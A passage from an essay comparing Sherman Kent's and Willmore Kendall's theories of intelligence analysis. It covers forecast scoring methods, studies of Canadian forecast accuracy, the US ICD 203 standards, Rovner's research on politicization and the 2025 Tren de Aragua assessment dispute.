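Kendall's Pearl Harbor example also counts against him. An officer who told Roosevelt the day and hour of the Japanese attack would have made an absolute prediction, and it would have been among the most useful reports of the war, because the fleet could have put to sea. Such a warning does not assume that the reader is helpless, and a reader who commands a navy hardly needs an analyst to list his options. Contingent prediction is more useful when the event is some way off and nobody can know the date, as with de Gaulle, who did not return to power until 1958. But a forecast that changes what leaders do is hard to check afterwards, a drawback Kendall seems to have ignored.

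### The three-mile limit

An analyst must know something about America to say what American action can achieve. Kendall thought Kent's plan prevented this, because Kent accepted the customary separation of foreign intelligence from domestic affairs. Kendall said this separation produced officials whose research had to stop at the three-mile limit, the edge of American territorial waters, "even when the thread they are following runs right across it." Their reports considered only the American policy already in force, because the alternatives counted as "domestic matters."

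Kendall was judging Kent by Kent's own standard here. Kent claimed the authority of the scientific method, and a scientist does not decide in advance to ignore some of the causes. Clayton's request for relief money shows the problem. The Chinese government's response to the next famine might depend on whether it expected Congress to pay again. Nobody could estimate that response without forming a view about Congress, which Kent's approach excluded from intelligence analysis.

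The charge conflates American policy with American politics, and it is weaker on policy. Kent did allow analysts to compare alternative courses of action, though only when policymakers asked. He and Kendall differ mainly over who may initiate such comparisons. Kent's analysts may not examine an option if no policymaker thinks of it or if the one in charge would rather not discuss it, whereas Kendall's would raise it themselves.

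Kendall had the stronger argument on politics. The CIA abridgement of Kent's book describes the domestic knowledge it excludes as the sort "which lies behind the police function." There are good reasons to keep a secret agency away from police work against its own citizens, but they do not explain why an analyst should ignore a vote in Congress that he can read about in the newspaper.

Kent's better reason, as Davis sets it out, was a division of labour in which analysts would supply expert knowledge of the outside world and people with expert knowledge of American politics would use it to make policy. This works well enough when somebody can combine the two kinds of knowledge at the end, but badly when foreign leaders are guessing what Washington will do, because an analyst then needs some knowledge of American politics just to predict what those leaders will do.

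### Planners and laymen

Kendall's last criticism was that Kent would have analysts work as research assistants to "policy planners" such as George Kennan, who ran planning at the State Department. Kendall thought this left out the "most crucial aspect" of intelligence, which was to give "politically responsible laymen" the knowledge that determines the "pictures" of the world in their heads. Politically responsible laymen here are people who must answer to voters for their decisions.

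Kendall took the phrase about pictures from Lippmann, whom Kent had quoted to support separating intelligence from policymaking. Kendall was more interested in what policymakers believe.

His reasons go back to his work on democracy. *The Political Thought of Willmore Kendall*, a study later published in *The Political Science Reviewer*, sets out the interpretation of Locke in his 1941 book. In Kendall's reading, Locke puts no limit on what a majority may do, and individuals have only the rights that society grants them through its majority. Kendall looked in Locke for something that would stop a majority from oppressing everyone else, and found only what he called a "latent premise" that the majority is rational and just. He withdrew that claim in 1966 because he could no longer find the premise in the text.

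That was Kendall's reading of Locke, but he also believed in majority rule himself, which gave him a particular reason to care about intelligence. If nothing stands above the majority, nothing can correct it, so its representatives need to understand the world they are acting on. Experts who brief other officials do not give the representatives that understanding. They may improve the policy, but the elected leaders will then approve something they do not understand, and the officials will in effect have made the decision.

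Davis thinks Kendall was apparently recommending that intelligence serve the leaders of Congress, and describes him as an opponent of the "imperial presidency." This may read some of Kendall's later views back into 1949. Law & Liberty's review of Christopher Owen's biography places his developed defence of Congress in the last of three phases, after a 1958 essay in which he sided with Athens against Socrates. By then he was arguing that members of Congress, who consult their own districts and bargain with one another, were more likely to hold the country together than a president with a national programme. The "laymen" he wrote about in 1949 could easily have included the president.

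Kent would probably have answered that Kendall had picked the hardest readers to reach. He believed that analysts could usually count on good relations with working officials, but less often as the issue became more "august." Presidents have little time to read, and somebody has to prepare their papers. Kendall could reply that this is a reason to write better papers for presidents, and that analysts who give up on elected leaders leave them to be briefed by people who want something from them.

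Disagreement among elected leaders is a more serious problem for Kendall's theory. If the president wants to keep de Gaulle out of office and the chairman of a Senate committee wants him in, the theory does not specify whose goal the analysts should serve, at least until a majority has settled the matter. Davis observes that an intelligence unit needs enough independence from the administration to earn the trust of Congress, and that Kent paid this point little attention. A senator has little reason to trust an assessment from people who are helping the president carry out his plans. This is a good argument for Kent's arrangement, and it is based on the needs of the same elected leaders Kendall wanted analysts to serve.

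### From analyst to adviser

Kendall says very little about what would stop his analyst from becoming an advocate. Someone who has spent a month showing that American aid could save a French government will probably want the aid sent, and may be slow to notice that it isn't working. Kent feared that analysts would pick up a "line" from the policy office that employed them, but Kendall's analyst could develop one without that office's influence.

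Kendall knew that scholars could end up fighting for a policy. In a footnote, he complains that Kent's views on *kämpfende Wissenschaft*, a Nazi expression for scholarship used to serve the state's aims, "vary sharply from chapter to chapter." But he criticises Kent only for inconsistency, and in the passages Davis quotes, Kendall proposes no safeguard of his own.

A contingent prediction still lets an honest analyst say that outside action will make no difference. Leaders need to know that as much as what they can change. But an analyst whose job is to find things the government can influence has a strong incentive to report some even when there are none, and Kendall does not say who would check those claims.

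Kendall's defenders can also point out that Kent's analysts are not as neutral as they look. According to Ard, Grace groups the historian and OSS veteran Arthur Schlesinger Jr. with Kendall as critics who thought intelligence and policy were intertwined. Schlesinger argued that even choosing facts requires a value judgement. An analyst who decides that Brother Nepomuk's geology matters more than his religion has already judged what his government cares about. This is a fair point, but it shows only that both analysts make value judgements. Kendall's analyst makes larger ones, because he picks the events his government might try to change.

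Kendall had little trust in experts, so it is odd that he would let them tell a leader which parts of a situation he can change. Analysts who do this also decide, largely unnoticed, which options the leader never hears about. If things go badly, voters can remove the leader but not the analysts.

Davis thinks Kendall's analysts, as wise men inside the political process, sound a lot like the policy planners Kendall scorned. He suggests that they are even closer to the regional and functional directors who, in later decades, worked on the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. These directors know what the president wants, follow American politics and look for things the United States can change. Nobody expects them to be neutral about the president's policy, and they depend on intelligence that other people write. Kendall may have described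 well a job that every government needs done, but someone else still has to establish facts, such as whether French prices are rising, and report them even when they contradict the president.

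## What counts as good intelligence on each view

Suppose an analyst reports, correctly and on good evidence, that bread prices in France are rising, and the president reads the report but does what he would have done anyway. The report can still be good intelligence by Kent's standard, but it is worthless by Kendall's because it did not change what the president did.

Neither Kent nor Kendall proposed a way of scoring analysis. Comparing their standards requires inferring them from what each man said intelligence was for, and using scoring methods from statistics and weather forecasting.

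### The standard each man implied

Two of Kent's four requirements for intelligence, completeness and accuracy, concern the judgement itself, and his seven stages of research add that the analyst must have reached it soundly. A competent critic with the same evidence could check all three without knowing who would read the paper.

The other two, timeliness and fitness for action, do depend on the reader. Kent cared a great deal about influence, but he thought analysts should get it by being right. In his last published words on the subject, which Davis quotes, Kent imagined intelligence officers with three wishes: to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. He warned that officers who wished only for influence could come to seem "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one at that." If they put knowing and being believed first, influence might follow by luck,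 as he thought it often had.

Kent also wanted estimates that critics could check. He liked to state uncertainty as betting odds, and one of his deputies, R. Jack Smith, complained that this was turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town." Kent replied, in Davis's slightly cleaned-up version, that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. If an office says "2-to-1" often enough, a critic can count how many of those events happened, which isn't possible with a phrase like "a real possibility."

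By Kendall's standard, an analysis is good if the leader who reads it acts in a way that serves his aims better than what he would have done without it. The same paper can therefore be good for one reader and worthless for another. A president who knows little about France may gain a lot from a summary, while a senator who has lived in Paris may learn nothing new from it.

This comparison is hard to make because nobody sees what the leader would have decided without the paper. The outcome of a decision also doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible, so a single case proves little.

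Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, made a similar distinction in weather forecasting, separating three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster thinks, *quality* is the match between forecasts and events, and *value* is the benefit decision-makers get from using the forecasts. Kent's standard includes consistency and quality, while Kendall's is value. By Kent's standard, an analyst who adopts his office's "line" against his own judgement fails on consistency even if the line turns out to be correct.

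### Two analysts and a hundred warnings

The quality of intelligence can differ from its value. For example, suppose a country might be attacked on 100 occasions and is attacked on 20 of them. Two analysts each estimate the probability of an attack on every occasion.

- Analyst A gives 10 cases a probability of 100%, and all 10 end in attack. A gives the other 90 cases 11.1%, and 10 of them end in attack.
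- Analyst B gives 50 cases 0%, and none ends in attack. B gives the other 50 cases 40%, and 20 of them end in attack.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Both analysts are perfectly calibrated. Attacks occurred in one of every nine cases that A put at 11.1%, and in two of every five that B put at 40%.

A and B are equally well calibrated, as is an analyst who says 20% every time, but their *Brier scores* differ. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an attack counts as 1 and no attack as 0, and lower is better. A makes no error in the 10 certain cases. In the other 90, the gap is 8/9 for each of the 10 attacks and 1/9 for each of the 80 quiet cases. The squares add up to about 8.9, so A's score over 100 cases is 0.089. B's errors all come from the 50 cases at 40%. Their squares add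 up to 20 × 0.36 plus 30 × 0.16, or 12, so B's score is 0.12, which makes A more accurate.

Suppose a leader with these forecasts can pay 10 to guard against an attack, and loses 100 if one comes when he is unguarded. Guarding prevents the damage but does not change whether the attack comes. As NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* explains for users of weather warnings, the best policy is to act whenever the probability is above the ratio of the cost to the loss, which here is 10%.

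With A's forecasts, this leader guards all 100 times, because even A's lower forecast is above 10%, and he spends 1,000. With B's, he guards 50 times, suffers no unguarded attacks, and spends 500. A second leader must pay 50 to guard against the same loss, so he guards only when the probability is above 50%. With A's forecasts, he guards 10 times and suffers 10 unguarded attacks, for a total of 1,500. With B's, he never guards and loses 2,000.

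*Decision value* is how much better a particular decision-maker does with a piece of analysis than without it, so measuring it requires a baseline. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, uses the cheaper of two policies as the baseline, always acting or never acting.

| | With A | With B | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.089 | 0.12 | 0.16 (saying 20% every time) |
| Total cost if guarding costs 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
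| Total cost if guarding costs 50 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A's forecasts are useless to the first leader, who would have guarded every time without them, and B's are useless to the second. A is good at telling when an attack is certain, which helps a leader for whom guarding is usually too expensive. B is good at telling when there is no danger, which helps a leader who would otherwise always guard. The two analysts are equally useful when guarding costs 25. B is more useful when it costs less, and A is more useful when it costs more.

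### What an accuracy score measures

The Brier score is more closely tied to decisions than this example suggests. It equals twice the loss a forecast causes, averaged with equal weight over every possible ratio of cost to loss.

The proof is short. Set the loss from an unguarded attack at 1 and call the cost of guarding *q*, so that *q* is also the ratio. A leader who receives a probability *p* guards if *p* is greater than *q*. He can go wrong in two ways:

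1. The attack comes and he has not guarded. He loses 1, but with perfect foresight he would have paid *q*, so the mistake costs him 1 − *q*. This happens for every *q* above *p*. The average over all ratios is the integral of (1 − *q*) from *p* to 1, which is (1 − *p*)²/2.
2. No attack comes and he has guarded. The mistake costs him *q*, and it happens for every *q* below *p*. The average is the integral of *q* from 0 to *p*, which is *p*²/2.

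Each result is half the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. In the example, where the loss is 100 and there are 100 cases, the avoidable loss averages 444 with A and 600 with B.

Schervish (1989) gives the general result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. His method of comparing forecasters includes every *proper* scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases. A scoring rule is proper if stating his real opinion gives a forecaster the best score he can expect. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If critics graded B on the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, B could improve his score by saying 0% in the cases where he believed 40%. His average gap in those cases would fall from 0.48 to 0.40, but the leader for whom guarding costs 10 would stop guarding and lose 2,000.

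*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) explains what Schervish's theorem means in practice. Someone who does not yet know what decisions he will face can still work out how much he expects to lose by acting on a belief, by averaging over the decisions he might face. The Brier score is the right measure of that loss if he has no reason to think that any one ratio of the harm from a false positive to the harm from a false negative is more likely, or comes with higher stakes, than another.

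An accuracy score therefore measures how useful an analyst is to a client whose stakes are unknown. This makes Kent's standard more practical than it first looks, because his separate unit would serve many consumers, some of whom would not say what they were planning, and could hardly tailor its work to any one of them. Guidance from policymakers would let analysts do so. If they learn that a precaution is cheap and the possible loss is enormous, they should concentrate on finding the cases that are safe to ignore.

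Weighting all ratios equally is an assumption about the client. Levinstein shows that giving extra weight to ratios near 0 and 1 produces the logarithmic score, while giving it to ratios near the middle produces the spherical score. In the worked example, a leader who knows only that his ratio is below 0.4 would spend on average 1,000 with B and about 1,061 with A, so B is the better choice despite being less accurate. Defence against a surprise attack may often fall in that range, because some precautions are cheap and the loss could be vast.

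Accuracy and value are also less closely linked when more than two outcomes are possible. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships*, a study of how fruit growers protect an orchard against frosts and freezes, starts from the finding that a more accurate forecast is not necessarily more valuable in such cases. Most political questions have more than two possible outcomes. A French government might survive, fall to de Gaulle or fall to somebody else, and the United States might want to respond differently to each.

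Levinstein also assumes that the decision-maker's action has no effect on whether the event occurs, just as taking an umbrella does not change the chance of rain. This assumption matters most for Kendall, because his president reads about France in the hope of changing what happens there. The theorem therefore connects accuracy with decision value only for the kind of event that interested Kendall least. A forecast is much harder to score when the leader's own action may make it wrong.

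An analyst can also help a leader without forecasting well. Suppose analyst C says 20% every time, which is calibrated but gives no information about when attacks are coming. C also tells the first leader about a way of guarding that costs 5 instead of 10. The leader guards on all 100 occasions and spends 500, the same as he would with B. C has a worse Brier score than A or B, but gets full credit under Kendall's standard for the advice about guarding, which an accuracy score doesn't count.

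### When the leader misuses a forecast

All of these totals assume that leaders respond sensibly to probabilities. Once they don't, decision value can reward an analyst for being dishonest.

Suppose the leader who can guard for 10 ignores any warning below 50%. If B gives his honest estimate of 40% in 50 cases, the leader does not guard and loses 2,000 in total. If B says 60% in those cases instead, the leader guards each time and spends 500 in total. B is then no longer calibrated, and his Brier score worsens from 0.12 to 0.14, but the leader saves 1,500.

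Nothing Davis quotes suggests that Kendall would have approved. But if intelligence is judged only by whether the leader decided better, there is no reason to object, and an analyst who believes in his cause can often tell himself that the leader needs to be pushed.

The exaggeration also harms other readers. The leader who has to pay 50 for protection does nothing when he reads B's honest 40%, and loses 2,000. If he reads 60% instead, he pays for protection 50 times and spends 2,500. This is a strong reason to keep Kent's standard even if decisions are what ultimately matter. Leaders with different interests can all use an honest probability. An analyst who exaggerates for one of them has to know how that leader will react and hope that nobody else relies on the paper.

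### Sources that are better for everyone

Kent and Kendall would have nothing to argue about if one source of analysis were better for every possible reader. Blackwell (1951) studied this kind of comparison in *Comparison of Experiments*. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states in economic terms that one signal is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker who updates his beliefs correctly can expect to do at least as well with the first.

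A and B cannot be ranked this way, because each is better for some leaders. But suppose a fourth analyst, D, gave a 100% chance of attack in the same 10 cases as A, and split A's other 90 cases into 45 with no chance and 45 with a 22.2% chance. If D were also calibrated, no leader who used the probabilities properly would do worse with D than with A, because he could ignore the split and treat all 90 cases as A did.

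A comparison based on guarding or not guarding also holds for leaders with more options, provided there are only two possible states of the world, such as attack and no attack. Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that, in this two-state case, if one source is at least as good as another for every choice between two actions, it is at least as good for choices among many.

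Such improvements do happen. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, compared a single detailed forecast with an ensemble, a large set of forecasts run from slightly different starting points. For users with very low or very high cost-to-loss ratios, the single forecast was no more valuable than past weather records. The ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast at every ratio.

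An intelligence service that found an equivalent of the ensemble could adopt it without deciding what intelligence is for. More often, a service has limited staff and must choose what to improve, as in the choice between what A knows and what B knows. To make that choice, it needs to know something about its readers.

### Measuring real analysis by Kent's standard

Few intelligence organisations track the accuracy of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, attribute this partly to analysts' reluctance to use numbers and partly to the lack of any routine record of outcomes. A Canadian unit gave them a rare chance to measure accuracy.

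The unit was the Middle East and Africa Division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes policy-neutral assessments for the Privy Council Office and senior officials elsewhere in the Canadian government. From March 2005 to December 2011, its 15 analysts attached probabilities to their forecasts on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. For example, they judged it very unlikely (1/10) that two unnamed countries would decide on an offensive war in the following six months. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Two experts from outside the division later determined what had happened and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

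The forecasts were very accurate. Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.240. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes. Stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were too cautious.

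The analysts were more cautious on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts who must defend their work to sceptical managers and readers prefer to understate what they know. They consider this a lesser fault than overconfidence, and it was fairly easy to correct. When they moved each forecast to a more extreme point on the unit's own scale, the average gap shrank to less than 5 points.

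By Kendall's standard, the same underconfidence could matter more. The correction raised 75% forecasts to 90%. If protection costs a leader 80 and would prevent a loss of 100, he should act only when the probability of the loss is above 80%. He would therefore act on the corrected forecast but not on the original, so an analyst's underconfidence could leave him unprotected.

The study has several limits:

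- **Many judgements dropped out.** The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. About 16% of those were worded too vaguely for a number, and about 20% of the rest had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes tested how much this mattered. Counting the vague forecasts as 50% raised the Brier score to 0.097, and giving the unclear outcomes partial credit raised it to 0.090, so these exclusions do not explain the good results.
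- **The forecasts were a team product.** Managers reviewed them and colleagues commented on them, so the scores reflect how the division worked as well as the skill of individual analysts.
- **Comparisons with other forecasters are weak.** The best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes. They answered different questions, and nobody knows how they would have done on the Canadian ones.
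- **The study says nothing about decisions.** It covers one division in one government, and no one measured whether Canadian ministers chose better because of its reports.

Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts, which have the form "if X happens, then Y is likely." These made up 15% of the judgements and are the closest to what Kendall wanted, though they meet his definition only if somebody outside can influence X.

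For a second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) started with 3,622 forecasts and translated verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers. They could code 2,013 of the forecasts, and again found very good calibration and too little confidence. The two studies are good evidence that careful government analysts can meet the accuracy part of Kent's standard, but they do not test completeness or the quality of the reasoning.

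### The American standards

*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, requires American intelligence agencies to apply both Kent's and Kendall's standards at once. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.

Much of the directive could have come from Kent. Analysts must be objective, consider contrary information, use all available sources and explain how good they are. They must separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and must not let a preference for a particular policy influence their conclusions. An ombuds, a senior official who handles complaints in confidence, looks into concerns about bias and *politicization*, meaning shaping analysis to suit a policy or a political preference.

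The directive also requires analysis to reach customers in time for them to act on it, so analysts must keep track of customers' activities and schedules. Under the fifth of its nine *tradecraft standards*, rules on how analysts do and show their work, a paper should be relevant to the customer and deal with "prospects, context, threats, or factors affecting opportunities for action." The last of these is close to Kendall's wish to show leaders what they could influence, although the directive does not require analysts to say how the United States could influence it.

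An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, complains that the directive lists relevance fifth of nine standards, on its sixth page, and that analysts could conclude it is not a primary concern. The complaint gives the order too much weight, because the directive does not rank the standards. It lists accuracy eighth and puts the requirement to be timely before all nine.

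A more serious imbalance is in how the agencies check compliance. Under the directive, reviewers regularly check finished papers against the standards. They can see whether a paper discusses opportunities for action, but not whether any leader took one or would have done so without the paper. They therefore judge relevance by what the analyst writes, which a critic like Kent can grade but from which Kendall would learn very little.

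Even that kind of grading is unreliable. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a journal editorial, summarises Marcoci and colleagues' finding that single raters applied the tradecraft standards inconsistently and that a dependable assessment required a group of at least three. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that prominent insiders shaped such norms without testing them, and that some of the recommended practices may make analysis worse. An intelligence paper can follow every rule of sound reasoning and still be wrong, so an agency has to compare its judgements with events to know whether they are accurate.

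The analytic standards in ICD 203 have changed little in recent years. *IC Analytic Standards*, an official web page, dates them to 2007, with revisions in January 2015 and June 2023. The amendments attached to the directive are technical and concern the ombuds and annual training. A list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows 2025 amendments to several others but none to ICD 203. However, the list gives only the 2015 date for ICD 203, so it omits the 2023 revision and may omit a later one.

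The directive's treatment of probability might have disappointed Kent. It requires analysts to express likelihood using one of two sets of terms, in which each term covers a range of percentages. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. In the worked example, B's 40% would become "unlikely," and the leader who can guard at a cost of 10 would still know to guard. A's 11.1% would become "very unlikely," which could mean 6% or 19%, so the leader could no longer tell whether guarding was worth the money.

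## Does closeness to policymakers bend analysis?

Kent thought that analysts who worked for policymakers would let those policymakers' preferences shape their conclusions, even if a directive forbade it. His case for a separate unit depends on this being true.

Kent worried more about closeness to policymakers as he got older. In 1949 he had wanted constant contact between analysts and policymakers, provided the analysts had their own boss. Davis found that Kent, in his last years at the CIA and in lectures afterwards, stressed independence more and guidance less. Kent warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown," to the policy offices in Washington, "will become policy advocates and begin to serve power rather than truth." Other CIA leaders and some of his own staff resisted this change of emphasis.

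### How analysis gets bent

The crudest way to bend analysis is to order analysts to do it. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) reports the memories of George Allen, an intelligence official during the Vietnam War. Allen recalled that in the early 1960s military analysts had to write "Headway Reports" on the campaign against the insurgents, which recorded signs of progress and left out bad news. A separate organisation protects analysts well against such orders from a general, who cannot command its staff, but not against orders from their own chief.

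Promotions and dismissals can bend analysis even when nobody orders analysts to change their conclusions. US Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of the Soviet missile threat than other agencies did when the Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and bombers. Rovner cites historians who concluded that the service promoted analysts who supported its interests. Keeping analysts' careers separate from policymakers would remove that incentive for most of them, but a president usually chooses the head of intelligence, who can then replace the people below him.

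Analysts can also guess what their boss wants. Paul O'Neill, a Treasury secretary under George W. Bush, said that "you don't have to issue an edict, or twist arms, or be overt." A leader who reveals what he wants to justify will get one-sided information without ordering it, and some CIA analysts said that Robert Gates's close editing had this effect in the 1980s. An analyst who works apart from policymakers can still learn what the president wants from a newspaper. Separation helps only if the analyst has less to gain by supplying what the president wants, and he may still want to be invited back. In *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal* (2015), Rovner called softening assessments to keep access to policymakers "soft politicization."

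Sometimes leaders put no pressure on analysts because both already believe the same thing. Before the October 1973 war, Israel's leaders and its military intelligence service both believed that Egypt would not attack without long-range bombers and Scud missiles, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Commanders at the front sent warnings from 24 September, but Israel took its first steps towards mobilising only on 5 October, the day before the attack. A separate unit might have supplied a second opinion, but such units can have fixed ideas of their own, as Kent's office did about Cuba in 1962.

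### When leaders interfere

Rovner, a political scientist, starts by asking why a president would risk a scandal by trying to change intelligence that he has no duty to read or follow.

Rovner argues that leaders want intelligence for use in public. An estimate carries the authority of secret information, which helps leaders win support for a policy, but a normal estimate is full of doubts and qualifications. He therefore expects leaders to interfere with estimates when they have both publicly committed themselves to a policy and face what he calls a *critical constituency*, a domestic group that could wreck the policy or the leader's career. This group might be the voters, the leader's party, the legislature or a determined single-issue lobby.

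He tested this against three explanations based on closeness or control:

- **Personal closeness.** Intelligence chiefs who spend a lot of time with leaders are easier to persuade.
- **Organisational closeness.** Leaders have more chances to influence an agency that is mixed up with policy offices. Rovner built both of these on the work of Stephen Marrin, who measured closeness by an agency's formal autonomy, its physical distance from policymakers and how often senior people meet.
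- **Dependence.** An agency that needs a leader's help to keep its money, freedom or prestige will give way to him.

Rovner used six cases in three pairs. *Fixing the Facts* (2011), his book, presents the same argument and covers the same episodes. By his account, the cases include almost all the prominent ones in the United States and Britain over forty years. He left out a claim about Margaret Thatcher because he could not verify it, and the charges against the Reagan administration because it was unclear whether politicization had occurred. Where no document proved interference, he required three other signs: accusations from several sources, a sudden departure from normal methods, and an estimate that hid doubt or disagreement.

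The first pair of cases concerns Vietnam. In 1964 Kent's own office sent the White House two estimates that undercut the case for fighting there. The office rejected the theory that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbours, and it described growing splits among the communist states. President Johnson had not yet committed to a larger war and faced little opposition at home, and his officials ignored both estimates. By 1967 he was committed and faced an antiwar movement. When the CIA calculated that the enemy's forces were perhaps twice as large as the military had reported, the White House made the agency accept the lower figure.

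Personal closeness can explain the difference, but organisational closeness cannot, because the CIA's formal position had not changed between those years. John McCone, the director in 1964, had a cold relationship with Johnson, while Richard Helms, the director in 1967, regularly attended high-level discussions. Rovner argues that domestic politics better explains the timing, but these two cases are not enough to show which explanation is right.

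The Nixon administration is a harder test because Nixon was not close to the CIA. He distrusted the agency and was hostile to Helms, but he still wanted its analysts' endorsement. In 1969, as Congress turned against his plan for a missile defence system, the administration pressed intelligence officials to alter their estimate of a new Soviet missile. The analysts doubted that the missile could destroy America's own missiles in a first strike, or that Moscow was committed to trying.

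A reorganisation in 1973 abolished Kent's old office and brought estimates closer to policymakers, and by 1976 congressional investigations had left the agencies weaker and in great need of presidential protection. Both organisational theories therefore predict heavier pressure in 1976 than in 1969, but it was lighter. President Ford, facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, allowed a group of well-known hardliners called Team B to compete with the agencies' estimate of Soviet strength, and nobody tried to force officials to change their draft.

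Rovner's theory was also partly wrong about this case, because it predicted direct pressure. He explains that Ford meant to return to arms control after the election and did not want to push the agencies too far. That is plausible, but using a leader's private intentions to explain a failed prediction makes the theory harder to refute.

The last pair compares Washington and London before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British intelligence is more closely tied to ministers than American intelligence is to the White House, yet both governments pressed their agencies for more certainty about Iraq's weapons than the evidence allowed. In the United States, the pressure was greatest just before Congress voted on the war and when officials began to worry about public support. In Britain, the government published an intelligence dossier to overcome criticism from the public and its own Labour Party.

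In these six cases, political stakes at home are better than distance from policymakers at explaining when leaders interfere. But six cases is a small sample, and Rovner himself judged both the amount of pressure and the strength of its supposed causes. If these are nearly all the prominent cases, few remain for testing the theory.

The bigger problem with using Rovner's study to judge Kent's view is that Rovner set out to explain interference by leaders, which happens when analysts disagree with them. If analysts have already absorbed a leader's views, he has no reason to interfere, and no scandal results. Rovner calls this condition "excessive harmony," but his six cases do not test what causes it. It is close to what Kent most feared when he wrote about a "slant" or a "line." The Headway Reports and the Air Force's missile estimates both came from analysts employed by the consumers of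 their work. These examples suggest that Kent was right about what routinely happens inside a policy organisation, even if Rovner is right about what presidents do in a crisis.

Rovner's results also concern when leaders press agencies more than whether the pressure works. An agency's dependence may not predict when a leader will press it, but it could still affect whether its analysts give way.

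### Choosing among finished papers

Brown thinks this concern is misplaced. He says policymakers make their decision first and then pick whatever intelligence supports it, and that there is little evidence they pressure analysts, which is how most people imagine politicization. On this view, Kent's separation guards against a rare harm but makes a common one worse, since policymakers who had worked with analysts from the beginning might have reached a better decision.

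Rovner would accept some of this. He says that examples of outright pressure on analysts are hard to find, and that with so many agencies, an official who dislikes one paper can usually find another. But nobody has counted how often officials pressure analysts or pick the papers they prefer. Leaders also have good reason to hide any pressure, whereas selective quotation happens in public.

The count of enemy forces in 1967 shows why selection may not be enough. The White House already had the military's lower figure and could have quoted it, but it also wanted the CIA's agreement because a public split would have helped opponents of the war. Selection can also influence what analysts write next, because those who write cautious papers will notice if a president cites only the alarming ones.

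### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua

In 2025 the National Intelligence Council, the successor to Sherman Kent's office, came under pressure over a Venezuelan gang. The council writes assessments on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies and answers to the director of national intelligence, then Tulsi Gabbard.

*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, by Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington research institute, reconstructs the events from press reports. In late January Stephen Miller, a deputy chief of staff at the White House, asked for an assessment of the gang Tren de Aragua, which the council delivered in late February. On 15 March President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets a president expel citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. His proclamation stated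 that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government, although the council had concluded that it was not.

The *New York Times* reported the contradiction on 20 March. Four days later Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment and, by the end of the week, produce a new one that reflected "basic common sense." On 3 April he wrote to a group of officials that they needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS," meaning Gabbard and the president. Savage, Barnes and Haberman published those words in the *New York Times* that May.

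The council finished its second memo, *Venezuela* (2025), on 7 April and kept its conclusion. According to FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump's Immigration Argument*, the council judged that Maduro's regime "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with TDA" and was not directing the gang's movement to the United States or its operations there. The council noted that Venezuelan security forces treated the gang as a threat, had fought it periodically since at least 2016 and had arrested some members in January 2025. It also reasoned that American intelligence would probably have detected the coordination and money needed to direct the gang, and that the gang's loose structure would have made it hard to direct at all.

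The FBI agreed that the regime was not directing the gang, but held that some Venezuelan officials helped members migrate and used them as proxies in the United States and elsewhere. Most of the other agencies did not find the reports that officials directed the gang credible. Some of those reports came from people in American custody, who might have hoped for lighter treatment in return for a useful story.

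Harding describes an innocent explanation for the request to revise. More than a month had passed, interviews with detained migrants had produced new information, and policymakers often ask analysts to look again. But some of the FBI's material was older than the council's first assessment. The FBI's dissent cites reporting "as of February 2024," and the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S* describes a January 2025 FBI memorandum on the subject.

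Joe Kent's emails are the stronger evidence. In the first, he wrote that sending gang members to America was the act of a hostile nation "even if" Venezuela's government was not specifically tasking or enabling the gang. He was nearly conceding the council's finding and asking it to describe the same facts differently. In the second, he said the reason for the rewriting was to protect Gabbard and Trump, which he would not have needed to say if he were only asking the council to consider new interviews.

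The timing fits Rovner's theory. According to press accounts, the request to rethink came only after Trump committed himself in public and the contradiction became known. Courts are not on Rovner's list of critical constituencies, but they could block the policy. On 1 May a federal judge in Texas, a Trump appointee, ruled against the use of the Act based on the meaning of its terms.

Officials also cited intelligence selectively. In April Gabbard said her office "fully supports" the assessment that the gang acted with the Maduro regime's backing, and Trump cited an FBI report in a speech. Brown's account covers these statements well but does not cover the emails.

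### The charge against the analysts

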